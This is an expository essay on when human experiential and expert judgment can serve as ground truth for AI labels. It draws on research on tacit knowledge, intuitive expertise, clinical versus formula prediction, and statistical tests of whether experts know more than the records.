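# Human experiential judgment as ground truth for AI decisions

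## What it means to treat experience as ground truth

In artificial intelligence, ground truth means the answers that developers treat as correct when they train or score a system. The term comes from remote sensing, where researchers have used it since the 1960s for measurements taken at ground level rather than from a distant image (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026, *Position*). In machine learning, the reference answer is often a person's verdict, such as a radiologist's reading of a scan, a patient's pain score or a contractor's choice between two chatbot replies. Many of these verdicts are experiential judgments, which rest on what the person has done, felt or lived through and which the person often cannot fully explain. An experiential judgment that comes from long practice at a task, such as a nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse, is also a skilled judgment. Annotators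 are the people, expert or lay, who supply labels or ratings for AI systems.

Whether an experiential judgment should be the standard of correctness depends on what it is about and who made it. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) gives a medical example of how much the second factor can matter. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers marked factual errors, section by section, in chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. A language model, GPT-5, searched the same text for errors and was scored against the human labels. On the sections where the annotators were unanimous, the model looked useless, because its precision, the share of its flags that the labels confirmed, was 2%. The annotators had agreed on an error in only six sections. The model found five of those, but it also flagged a great many sections that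 every annotator had passed.

Cecil and Freedman then sent the disputed sections to medical experts. The same alarms had a precision of 90% against an answer key that included the experts' verdicts, and also 90% against a second key that fact-checkers produced from published sources.

The two kinds of score are not strictly comparable, since the unanimous key covered 1,339 sections and the experts' key covered 1,730. The experts also read the model's comments before judging, so a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them. When two experts judged the same section, they disagreed about one time in five. Cecil and Freedman therefore treat the experts' judgments as another view of the data, not as definitive. Still, the disagreement between annotators and experts was mostly in one direction. In about 70% of the comparisons, the expert saw an error where the annotator had seen none.

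### How a label becomes the correct answer

A developer gathers examples and labels each one with the output the system should give, such as "contains an error". During training, an algorithm adjusts the system so that its outputs move closer to those labels. The developer keeps some labelled examples back and later counts how often the system matches them. Florian Jaton, who spent 30 months working inside AI teams, describes the examples as input data and the labels as output targets in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* (*Issues in Science and Technology*). He adds that systems which learn mostly from unlabelled material still need output targets for evaluation. Neither training nor evaluation checks whether the labels are correct. When a label is wrong, training pushes the system towards the mistake, and evaluation counts a correct output as an error.

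Högberg and colleagues list four choices that people make before any label exists: where, when and on whom to make observations; which features to record; who defines the categories; and who assigns them. The choice of categories alone can change how good a system appears. In one of their examples, a team trained a classifier to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. The team then merged the types into five, and a new classifier reached 92%. Which scheme is right depends on its use, so people choosing a landing site for a rover would have to say which kinds of ground they need to tell apart.

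The choice of judges matters most where the labels express preferences. Högberg and colleagues cite a study that used human ratings to align a version of GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers relied on 40 contractors and warned that this group did not represent the people who would use the model or be affected by it.

Researchers also choose how to word the question, and this choice is easy to overlook. Cecil and Freedman told their annotators that checking references was not part of the task. The medical experts could count a nonexistent publication as a minor inaccuracy, and some of the errors they confirmed involved missing information. The two answer keys therefore differ partly because the annotators and the experts used different definitions of "error".

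For *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, Högberg (2025) interviewed 15 researchers who build medical AI. She draws on the work of Annemarie Mol, in which the name of a single disease covers a patient's pain on walking, a radiologist's reading of an image and the vessels a pathologist examines. A developer who uses one of these as the label decides what the system will learn to predict, and a system that predicts the radiologist's reading well may still predict the patient's pain poorly.

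### How much follows from construction

Högberg and colleagues conclude that every ground truth is a human construction, not a neutral reading of nature. They want developers to document their choices, build more than one ground truth for the same problem and compare the results. Because experts disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier readings, they also reject two common pictures of the expert: the "oracle", who is always right, and the "sensor", who registers facts without interpreting them. They answer the objection that reference datasets are simply the best available representation of natural facts by arguing that different choices would have produced a different dataset.

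That reply is correct, but it leaves open whether a given dataset is mistaken, as their own mushroom example shows. A widely used benchmark sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous on the basis of a field guide. Its compiler put species of unknown edibility into the poisonous class, and later users can no longer tell which ones those were. The compiler chose the number of classes and chose to be cautious, but had no say in whether a particular species makes people ill. Some of the labels may well be false as claims about toxicity, even though all of them are sensible as advice about which mushrooms not to pick. The compiler's choices fixed which question a label answers, but the label can still answer that question wrongly.

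The same holds in physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked faculty members and graduate researchers to re-examine six benchmarks. Of 308 apparent model errors, the experts attributed 194 to the problem or its reference answer, 95 to the grading, and 19 to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Excluding the flawed questions left 116 of 202 in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, and raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score on that part from 47.3% to 78.7%. On four of the six benchmarks, the experts looked only at questions the model had supposedly failed, so the audit provides little evidence of how often wrong answers were marked correct because of a faulty key.

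One of the repairs separates the human part of a standard from the rest. A question asked for the lowest energy of a quantum magnet but did not specify which of two spin conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. An expert added the convention, which gave the question a single answer. The convention is clearly a human construction, but once it is fixed, the energy is not a matter of choice.

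### Knowledge that people cannot fully put into words

A physicist who corrects a reference answer can write out the derivation for a colleague to check line by line. Many judgments that become labels come with no such explanation. They rest on what is usually called tacit knowledge, which shows in what a person does but which the person cannot fully put into words. The best-known statement of the idea, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi and opens *The Tacit Dimension* (reissued 2009).

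Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explains how a cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say what she is doing, and even while holding a false theory of it. She attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular adjustments without attending to them. Polanyi calls the first kind of awareness focal and the second subsidiary, and he argues that a person cannot be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. For example, a player who looks at the bat misses the ball. Recognition works similarly. British police used a file of 550 facial features to build likenesses from witnesses' memories, but the picture was only one clue among others. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but Polanyi considers the lists useless until the students have learned to apply them at the bedside.

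Polanyi also had experimental evidence. Psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, yet misidentified them when asked. Polanyi thought such details could be uncovered. Motion studies, for example, can identify some of the movements in a skill, but the learner still has to discover how to coordinate them, which no instructor has managed to explain.

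The philosopher Gilbert Ryle reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he imagines a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every rule and maxim she can think of. The weak player memorises them all and still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. If applying a maxim well required knowing a further maxim about how to apply it, that maxim would require another, and no intelligent move could ever begin. Ryle concludes that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing facts. Dougherty notes in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How* that philosophers have argued about this ever since.

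Ryle conceded that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed. He thought of such statements as aids for learners, which people extract from good practice after the fact. A rubric, the written list of criteria that annotators or AI graders apply, is an aid of this sort. Ryle's regress applies to it, since someone still has to judge whether a criterion fits the case at hand. Labels have a related limit. Högberg reports that Lebovitz and colleagues studied five medical AI tools and found that the ground truths contained the experts' "know-what", meaning their conclusions, but not the "know-how" that mattered in clinical practice, including their ways of handling uncertainty.

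Which parts of tacit knowledge could someone write down? The sociologist Harry Collins gives the most useful answer, because he splits the idea up. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. They may be keeping a secret, or it may not occur to them that the listener needs to know.
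- Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do without the person being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language or the understanding that lets a cyclist cope with traffic.

Collins holds in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, that relational and somatic tacit knowledge can in principle become explicit. Collective tacit knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some future science of social life might change this. His example is a master baker. Machines can take over much of the work, but shared standards determine how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. He also insists that the three kinds usually occur together. A nurse's worry about a patient could draw on a remark from yesterday that nobody wrote down, the feel of the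 patient's skin, and a sense of what counts as odd behaviour in a man of that age and background. The remark is private information, a fact that the human judge uses but that is missing from the algorithm's data, and nothing in principle prevents staff from recording it.

*Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) objects that Collins ties "explicit" to what someone can explain, and so blurs the difference between a process in the world and a person's knowledge of it. A physicist's equations may explain how a bicycle stays up without the rider knowing them. The objection seems right, and it means that "could be written down" can mean either that an outsider could describe how a judgment comes about or that the judge could state reasons that a second person could examine. The outsider's description might be enough to build a system that reproduces the judgment, even if the judge can't state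 such reasons.

### Where a judgment comes from and what it is about

Experiential judgment draws on more than the tacit knowledge people gain through practice. *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) surveys how different disciplines use the phrase "lived experience". In one strand, it means expertise gained through practical engagement with the world. Phenomenologists use it to mean what an experience, such as pain, is like for the person having it. Sociologists stress perceptions and reactions shaped by social, cultural and historical circumstances, including what people learn from how others treat them. Practice, felt experience and social position are three separate grounds on which someone might claim that their judgment is more reliable than the data. One person may have all three. For example, a nurse with a chronic illness may also have been a patient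 in a country whose language she barely spoke.

Gautam and colleagues also report a recurring criticism that lived experience lacks scientific rigour. This criticism is too broad, because how far anyone can test a judgment depends more on what it is about than on where it comes from.

A judgment that predicts an outcome can be checked against what happens. Suppose a nurse judges that a patient will need intensive care within a day. If the day passes and the patient is recovering on the ward, the judgment was wrong. But this check is imperfect, because colleagues who heed her warning may prevent the outcome she predicted.

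A felt state is different. When a patient rates his pain at seven out of ten, a scan can't prove this first-person report wrong in the way that tomorrow's events can prove a forecast wrong, because the report's truth depends at least partly on how he feels. He can still get it wrong by misreading the scale, describing last night's pain, or giving a lower number because he wants to go home. A nurse's estimate of his pain is also about how he feels, and it is wrong if he feels otherwise.

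Some judgments are about value, such as an annotator's decision that a chatbot's joke to a recently bereaved user was cruel. No later event will settle whether the annotator is right. The judgment is faulty if it rests on a factual mistake, such as missing that the user had asked for a joke, or if the annotator would reverse it in an identical case with a different name attached. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether anything else could make it wrong. A developer who takes the majority's verdict as the label chooses whose verdict to use without resolving that dispute.

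Someone with authority over one target doesn't necessarily have it over another. A nurse with twenty years on a ward may be good at forecasting decline, and she has some skill at reading other people's pain. She has no special standing on whether a dying patient's treatment should continue, although she may have seen more of what is at stake than most people. Real labels also often mix the targets. Cecil and Freedman's experts sorted errors into major and minor. It is a question of fact whether a sentence about bleeding after amniocentesis is false, but calling the error major combines a forecast of harm with a view about how much that harm matters.

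### Reliability and validity

Two properties of a set of judgments are easy to confuse. Reliability is how consistently the same cases get the same judgments, across people or over time. Unwanted variation in judgments of the same case is noise. Validity is whether a judgment measures what it is supposed to measure. (Högberg and colleagues use "situated reliability" for something else, namely how far a dataset deserves trust in a particular setting.)

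Suppose five radiologists read the same X-ray of a wrist and all report no fracture. A month later they read it again and give the same answer. Their reliability, meaning the consistency of their answers, is perfect. Then a CT scan shows a fracture that was invisible from the angle of the X-ray. A sixth radiologist reading the X-ray would probably have missed it too, because the error came from the image they all relied on.

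Cecil and Freedman's data contain a real case of this kind. Their annotators also rated the accuracy of each answer as a whole on a three-point scale. In this quick overall rating, some of the longer answers received top marks from every annotator, but most of those answers contained at least one section that the final labels marked as an error. The annotators were unanimous on these answers even though their agreement across the whole dataset was poor. By the usual statistic, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, it was 0.16 for whole answers and 0.15 for individual sections.

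If two annotators disagree about a matter of fact, that proves at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right, and weaker still if they share their training and look at the same incomplete material. Reports of felt states can differ without error, since two patients with the same injury can feel different levels of pain. On questions of value, it is not clear that variation is noise. Two annotators who disagree about the joke to the bereaved user may each be accurately describing how it strikes people like them.

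## How experience produces good judgment, and when it fails to

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. When researchers asked how they knew, the nurses at first couldn't say. The researchers then went through particular incidents with them and identified a range of cues, some of them not yet in the nursing or medical literature. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the cues went into a training programme for new staff.

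Two psychologists who expected to disagree wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). Gary Klein had spent his career studying experts whose intuitions worked, while Daniel Kahneman had spent his showing how often intuition goes wrong. They ended up agreeing on most of what separates reliable intuition from unreliable intuition.

### From repeated cases to recognition

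Skilled judgment builds up gradually as a person meets many similar cases. Each case presents cues, such as the colour and amount of smoke coming from a building, and the outcome, such as the fire going out or the roof falling in, gives feedback on what the cues meant. After enough cases, the person remembers patterns that link certain cues to what usually follows. A new case with similar cues brings the pattern to mind without deliberate search. Herbert Simon, who studied chess players, concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". He and William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. Kahneman and Klein compare the nurse's ability to noticing that a friend looks tired, which most people can do without being able to list the signs.

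Klein's recognition-primed decision model covers both recognising a situation and deciding what to do about it. A fire commander sees that a situation is of a familiar type, and this brings one plausible course of action to mind. She imagines carrying it out in this building. If it would work, she gives the order, and if it has a flaw, she tries to adjust it. She turns to the next most plausible action only if she can't fix the flaw, and she never draws up a list of options to compare their merits.

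The model grew out of interviews that Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) conducted for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*. They asked 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. After each officer told the whole story, the interviewers went back through it and picked out the moments when more than one course of action had been possible, 156 in all. At 127 of these decision points, the officer had matched the situation to a familiar type and acted on the match. Officers compared two or more options at 18 points and had to invent a course of action at 11. They made 132 of the decisions in under a minute. Most did not feel that they had decided anything, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves.

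Experience can also help people recognize when a situation does not match those they know. One firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the seat of the fire, but the water did not have the usual effect. The house was also getting very hot and quiet. He did not know what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he reacted because the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not go together as they had in the fires he knew.

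Commanders relied less on recognition during a fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with. Recognition produced 10 of the 22 decisions there, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. The commanders also had more time and consulted one another, so inexperience with such fires may not be the whole explanation.

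The study describes how experienced commanders decide, but it offers little evidence that they decide well. Klein and colleagues were not testing whether the decisions were correct, and they found some errors of judgment. The accounts also came from memory, in a few cases more than five years after the event, and the team did not formally check whether different coders would classify the same decision the same way. A developer who wants to use a commander's verdicts as labels would need separate evidence that they are accurate.

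### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for skilled intuition. First, the environment must have what they call validity, meaning stable relationships between cues a person could observe and what happens next. This validity is a property of the task, not of a judgment. Second, the person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

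A burning building very probably gives early signs that it will collapse, and a sick infant gives early signs of infection. A share price is different, because if public information could predict it, traders would already have acted on it. Cues can be valid without making outcomes certain. A good poker player loses many hands, but her skill at spotting favourable bets still improves with practice. Even veterans may not meet the second condition. A firefighter who enters a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding has had no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

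A person's confidence does not show that either condition holds. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how he would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this the illusion of validity. Confidence often depends on how well the pieces of information fit together, even when they are flimsy or repeat one another.

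Unskilled intuitions can come as effortlessly as skilled ones. Suppose someone has to guess the final grade average of a student who read fluently at age four. Most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as the early reading, although the two are only weakly related. They have answered the easier question of how impressive the reading was, without noticing. An annotator who reports being certain may have done the same, so the report is weak evidence that the judgment is right unless someone has compared that annotator's past certainty with outcomes.

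In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed which professions develop expertise. He found it in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, among others. He found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The first group tended to have predictable outcomes and good feedback. It also helped if what they were judging didn't change in the meantime.

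Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. If they are right, a job title is too coarse a basis for choosing annotators, because the same person can meet both conditions for some questions and neither for others.

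*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) applies the conditions more loosely, citing them to justify using experts to calibrate automated graders of AI answers. It suggests that important tasks in intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet both conditions, but intelligence analysts and court judges are on Shanteau's list of poor performers. Its own test, on AI news reporting, measured how closely experts agreed with one another and how closely the automated grader matched them. Agreement is evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show that the experts had ever had feedback on whether their judgments were right.

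The best-known failure of experienced judges comes from politics. Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years studying long-term forecasts of strategic and economic events by highly educated experts, who did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because history depends on accidents that nobody could foresee. Their conclusion goes further than the result, which shows that the experts' expertise didn't help, though a different method might. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Tetlock's later work, in which "superforecasters", who use structured methods and regularly check their calibration, outperformed experts relying on unstructured judgment. At least some political events therefore seem to be predictable.

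### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital was famous for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He believed he could recognize the disease by the appearance of the tongue, so he went from patient to patient feeling their tongues. His predictions always came true because he was spreading the infection with his hands.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) uses the story to illustrate Robin Hogarth's earlier distinction between kind environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked ones, where it is poor, misleading or missing. The paper makes this distinction more exact by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases she later judges. The environment is kind if the two sets match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ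 systematically.

The main example is a personnel manager who uses a test to choose whom to hire. She never sees how low scorers would have done, because she rejects them. If the local university lowers its admission standards, strong candidates may stop applying without her noticing. The people she hires may do well because they get excellent mentors. The physician made a similar mistake, since his own actions produced the outcomes that seemed to confirm his judgment.

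A kind environment can still be difficult. If it is full of random error, a person who learns in it may predict badly, but more experience helps because the errors tend to average out. In a wicked environment, more cases may just repeat the false lesson, so twenty years in a job is a poor qualification unless the feedback was sound. When Hogarth and Soyer let participants watch simulated outcomes one after another, the participants gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. This suggests that people's usual errors come partly from the information they normally get.

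### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinical prediction, where a person weighs the information in their head, with mechanical prediction, where a fixed formula combines it. The predicted outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

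William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. The mechanical method was better in 63 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The mechanical advantage was at least 17 points in effect size on tasks such as predicting college performance, throat infections and suicide attempts. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2024) reports that, across 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgments, scores on assessment tools also predicted criminal offending better than people's unstructured judgments did.

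In nearly half the studies Grove counted, clinicians did as well as the formula. A hospital might still prefer the formula because it is cheaper, but these ties don't show that clinicians lack skill. Kahneman and Klein argue that people do worse than formulas mainly where cues are weak, because statistical analysis is better than people at detecting weak cues and a formula applies them consistently. They know of no study in this tradition in which clinicians missed a highly valid cue that the formula used. People also do worse in environments so predictable that only an occasional lapse of attention causes errors, as with automatic trains in airports.

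A formula also has requirements. Its designers need the right variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases, and conditions that will stay much the same. They could meet these requirements for student grades or loan defaults but mostly not for decisions on the fireground, and the clinical comparisons provide little evidence about that kind of work.

### Why a model of the judge can beat the judge

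A surprising result in this literature, known as bootstrapping, is that a simple formula built to imitate a judge predicts better than the judge does. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients, 861 in all, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

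Goldberg then compared both sets of predictions with the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses and the typical model's correlated .31, where 1 would be perfect. The models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated in 86% of cases. Even when he built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

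People get tired, bored and distracted, so a psychologist may rate the same profile differently on two occasions. These fluctuations have nothing to do with the patient and can only reduce accuracy. The formula keeps the weight that the psychologist usually gives to each score and discards the fluctuations. It also discards any real insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as when two scores together mean something that neither means alone. The formula is more accurate than the psychologist when the fluctuations reduce accuracy more than the insight improves it.

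Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

Judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Here Rₛ is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's ratings, and Rₑ is how well a second one predicts the diagnoses. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between their errors, so a positive C means the judge has some insight that a linear formula doesn't capture.

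For the typical psychologist, G was .68, Rₑ was .46, Rₛ was .77 and C was .08. The model's accuracy is therefore .68 × .46, or .31. Multiplying by .77 reduces the judge's linear part to .24. The extra insight adds about .05, which gives .29, close to the .28 that Goldberg observed (his figures are averages across judges). The psychologists did see something that the model missed, but their departures from the model lowered their accuracy slightly more than this insight raised it.

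Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average correlated .35 with the diagnoses, and a model of the average correlated only .33. Averaging had already cancelled much of the psychologists' inconsistency, so the model had less noise to remove, and it still lost the insight they shared.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the judges' own weights contributed little. He and Bernard Corrigan built formulas with random weights, keeping only the direction of each variable, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every variable equal weight. These were the average correlations with the true outcome in five studies:

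| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

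Formulas that weighted every variable equally beat the model of the judge every time. Consistency therefore explains why a model can outperform the person it imitates, but imitating the judge gives it no advantage over other consistent formulas. The judges contributed their knowledge of which variables mattered and in which direction.

Bootstrapping does not remove errors that judges make consistently, which also matters for AI systems trained on human labels. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it. A system trained on a radiologist's readings may average out her occasional errors, but it will learn any mistake she makes consistently.

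### What rules leave out

*Mind over Machine* (1986), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, is the best-known defense of human expertise. It argues that rules belong to the early stages of learning. A novice driver changes gear at a set speed, but an expert responds to the whole situation and no longer follows the rule. If engineers ask her for her rules, she can give only beginners' rules, and a machine built from them will not match her.

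Klein and his colleagues likewise found no fireground rule that a complete novice could safely apply without understanding the situation. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is sound advice but useless to someone who can't tell when a roof is about to collapse. At a chemical plant fire, the commander cooled the storage tanks with water before switching to foam. A rule could state that order, but he had to judge from heat waves and steam when the tanks were cool enough.

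Research on formulas shows that experts can recognize what matters in a case but fail to combine it into a good overall judgment. The clearest example is a study by Hillel Einhorn that Dawes describes. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients survived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival once a formula combined them. The formula still relied on the doctors' observations.

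Goldberg's result is evidence against the idea that experts, because they sense the whole pattern, must judge better than a simple sum of the scores. The psychologists shared the clinical lore that psychotic and neurotic profiles differed in how the scores combined, but the simple sums still did better. The same happened with the ellipses in the table, even though the experimenters had chosen a rule in which the features interacted.

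These comparisons don't test the Dreyfuses' point about perception, because somebody had already turned each case into numbers. Dawes claims only that no study had shown clinicians to be superior when both sides used the same codable variables. A nurse at the bedside has to notice what is worth recording, and she may use information that never reaches the record, so her judgment needs a different test. The Dreyfuses' objection is also weaker against current AI systems than against the hand-written rules of the 1980s. A system that learns from labelled images doesn't need anyone to state the cues, although it can only learn from what the images contain.

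### Two jobs compared

A neonatal nurse judges whether an infant is developing an infection, and a manager judges from an interview whether an applicant will do well in a job. Both have twenty years' experience and trust their instincts.

The nurse's task probably meets the first condition, since infections have early signs and researchers have identified some of them. The manager's cues are weaker, because how someone performs depends partly on future colleagues, training and luck. In Dawes's study of graduate admissions, the committee's ratings correlated only .19 with later faculty ratings, although that figure is based on 23 students. An equally weighted combination of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated .48 with the faculty ratings, so useful cues existed, but the committee used them poorly.

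The jobs differ more on the second condition. Suppose the nurse flags 20 of 200 infants. Within a day or two, blood tests confirm infection in 10 of the 20, and 2 of the 180 she did not flag also fall ill. She learns that half her warnings were right and that she missed two cases, and she can review how those two infants looked. As long as staff take the blood before starting treatment, her warning can't change the test result.

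Now suppose the manager has 100 applicants, 60 of whom would do well if hired, and picks 20 based on an impression unrelated to ability. On average, 12 of the 20 would do well. The company gives new staff excellent mentors, which raises the number to 16. A year later the manager sees a success rate of 80% and concludes that his instincts are good, although choosing at random would have worked just as well. He never finds out that 48 of the 80 people he rejected would have done well even without the mentors.

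A developer could reasonably use the nurse's verdict as a provisional label for infants who never had a blood test. A system trained on the manager's verdicts would learn to reproduce his impressions, and its close agreement with him would not be evidence of how well applicants would do the job. He could improve his predictions by scoring a few relevant qualities separately and adding up the scores. Dawes also advised clinicians to write down their predictions in advance, so that they would remember their failures as well as their successes. Even if the manager did this, his records would have no outcomes for rejected applicants unless the company hired some of them anyway.

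## Testing whether experienced people know more than the records

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review started the long comparison of clinicians with formulas, also gave the best-known example of when to overrule a formula. In it, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then the professor breaks his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should drop the prediction, however well the formula has done in the past. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in its designers' data.

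Experts sometimes have relevant information that a formula lacks. Doctors pick it up by talking to patients, and sports scouts by watching players. But people who overrule a formula nearly always believe they have such information, and some of them are relying on an uninformative impression, such as a firm handshake. To tell the difference, researchers need a way to use past decisions and outcomes to test whether a group of experts knows anything that isn't in the records. If it does, the experts' verdicts contain information that no system could learn from those records alone.

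### Why comparing accuracy is the wrong test

The obvious approach is to see who predicts better. If the algorithm wins, the expert seems to have nothing to add. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use a simple model to show that this doesn't follow:

Y = X + U + noise

Y is the outcome, X is what the records contain, and U is private information. The expert knows both X and U, but the algorithm has only X, so the best it can do is predict Y from X.

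In their simulation, X is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2, U falls anywhere between −1 and 1, and the noise has a variance of 1. The expert uses what she knows crudely. She notices only whether X and U are positive or negative, scores each as +1 or −1, and adds some random error of her own, also with a variance of 1:

Expert's forecast = sign(X) + sign(U) + her own noise

The usual measure here is mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. The algorithm's was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67. Even after the best possible rescaling of her forecasts, her error was 1.92.

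Now take a second expert who knows nothing about U and forecasts sign(X) plus noise. Replacing X with its sign adds 1/3 to his error, ignoring U adds another 1/3, and the two sources of noise add 1 each, for a total of 2.67. The informed expert has the same error, because reducing U to its sign adds as much error as ignoring it. Measuring accuracy therefore can't distinguish the two experts, and both are less accurate than the algorithm. Yet only the informed expert's forecast can improve the algorithm. Subtracting sign(X) from her forecast and adding a quarter of the remainder to the algorithm's prediction reduces the algorithm's error from 1.33 to about 1.21. Doing the same with the uninformed expert's forecast would only add noise.

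### Swapping the expert's decisions

Alur and colleagues therefore test a more specific claim. Their null hypothesis is that Y and the expert's prediction are independent given X. In other words, for someone who already has the records on a case, the expert's prediction carries no further news about the outcome. The test has four steps:

1. Find pairs of cases with the same recorded features.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two decisions, so that each case gets the decision she made about the other. The features and outcomes stay where they are.
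3. Count the mistakes in the resulting data.
4. Repeat this many times, and work out how often the swapped decisions fit the outcomes better than the real ones did, with ties settled at random.

That share is approximately the p-value, the probability that the expert would do this well by chance if the null hypothesis were true. If she knows nothing useful beyond the records, swapping her decisions between two identical-looking cases shouldn't matter, and the real data should look like any other arrangement. If swapping nearly always makes the fit worse, she was telling apart cases that look the same in the records.

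Any formula, however complicated, must give identical inputs the same prediction. Matching cases on identical features therefore rules out the explanation that the expert merely uses the recorded facts more cleverly than existing formulas do. The researcher does not need to know how the expert thinks or choose an algorithm for her to beat.

### Physicians and gastrointestinal bleeding

Emergency physicians have to decide whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, often before anyone knows where the blood is coming from. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score turns nine facts about a patient, including haemoglobin, pulse, liver disease and fainting, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines say patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

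Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 of these patients at three hospitals. They treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome, meaning an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of going home. About 42% of the patients had an adverse outcome.

| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with adverse outcomes who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
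|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The threshold of 7 gave the highest accuracy of those tried, but no hospital would want to use it, because out of 1,000 patients it would send home about 113 who went on to have an adverse outcome, while the physicians sent home about 4. The guideline threshold is a fairer comparison, since it misses only slightly more of these patients than the physicians did and avoids more unnecessary admissions. On accuracy alone, a hospital could argue for replacing the physicians' decision with the score.

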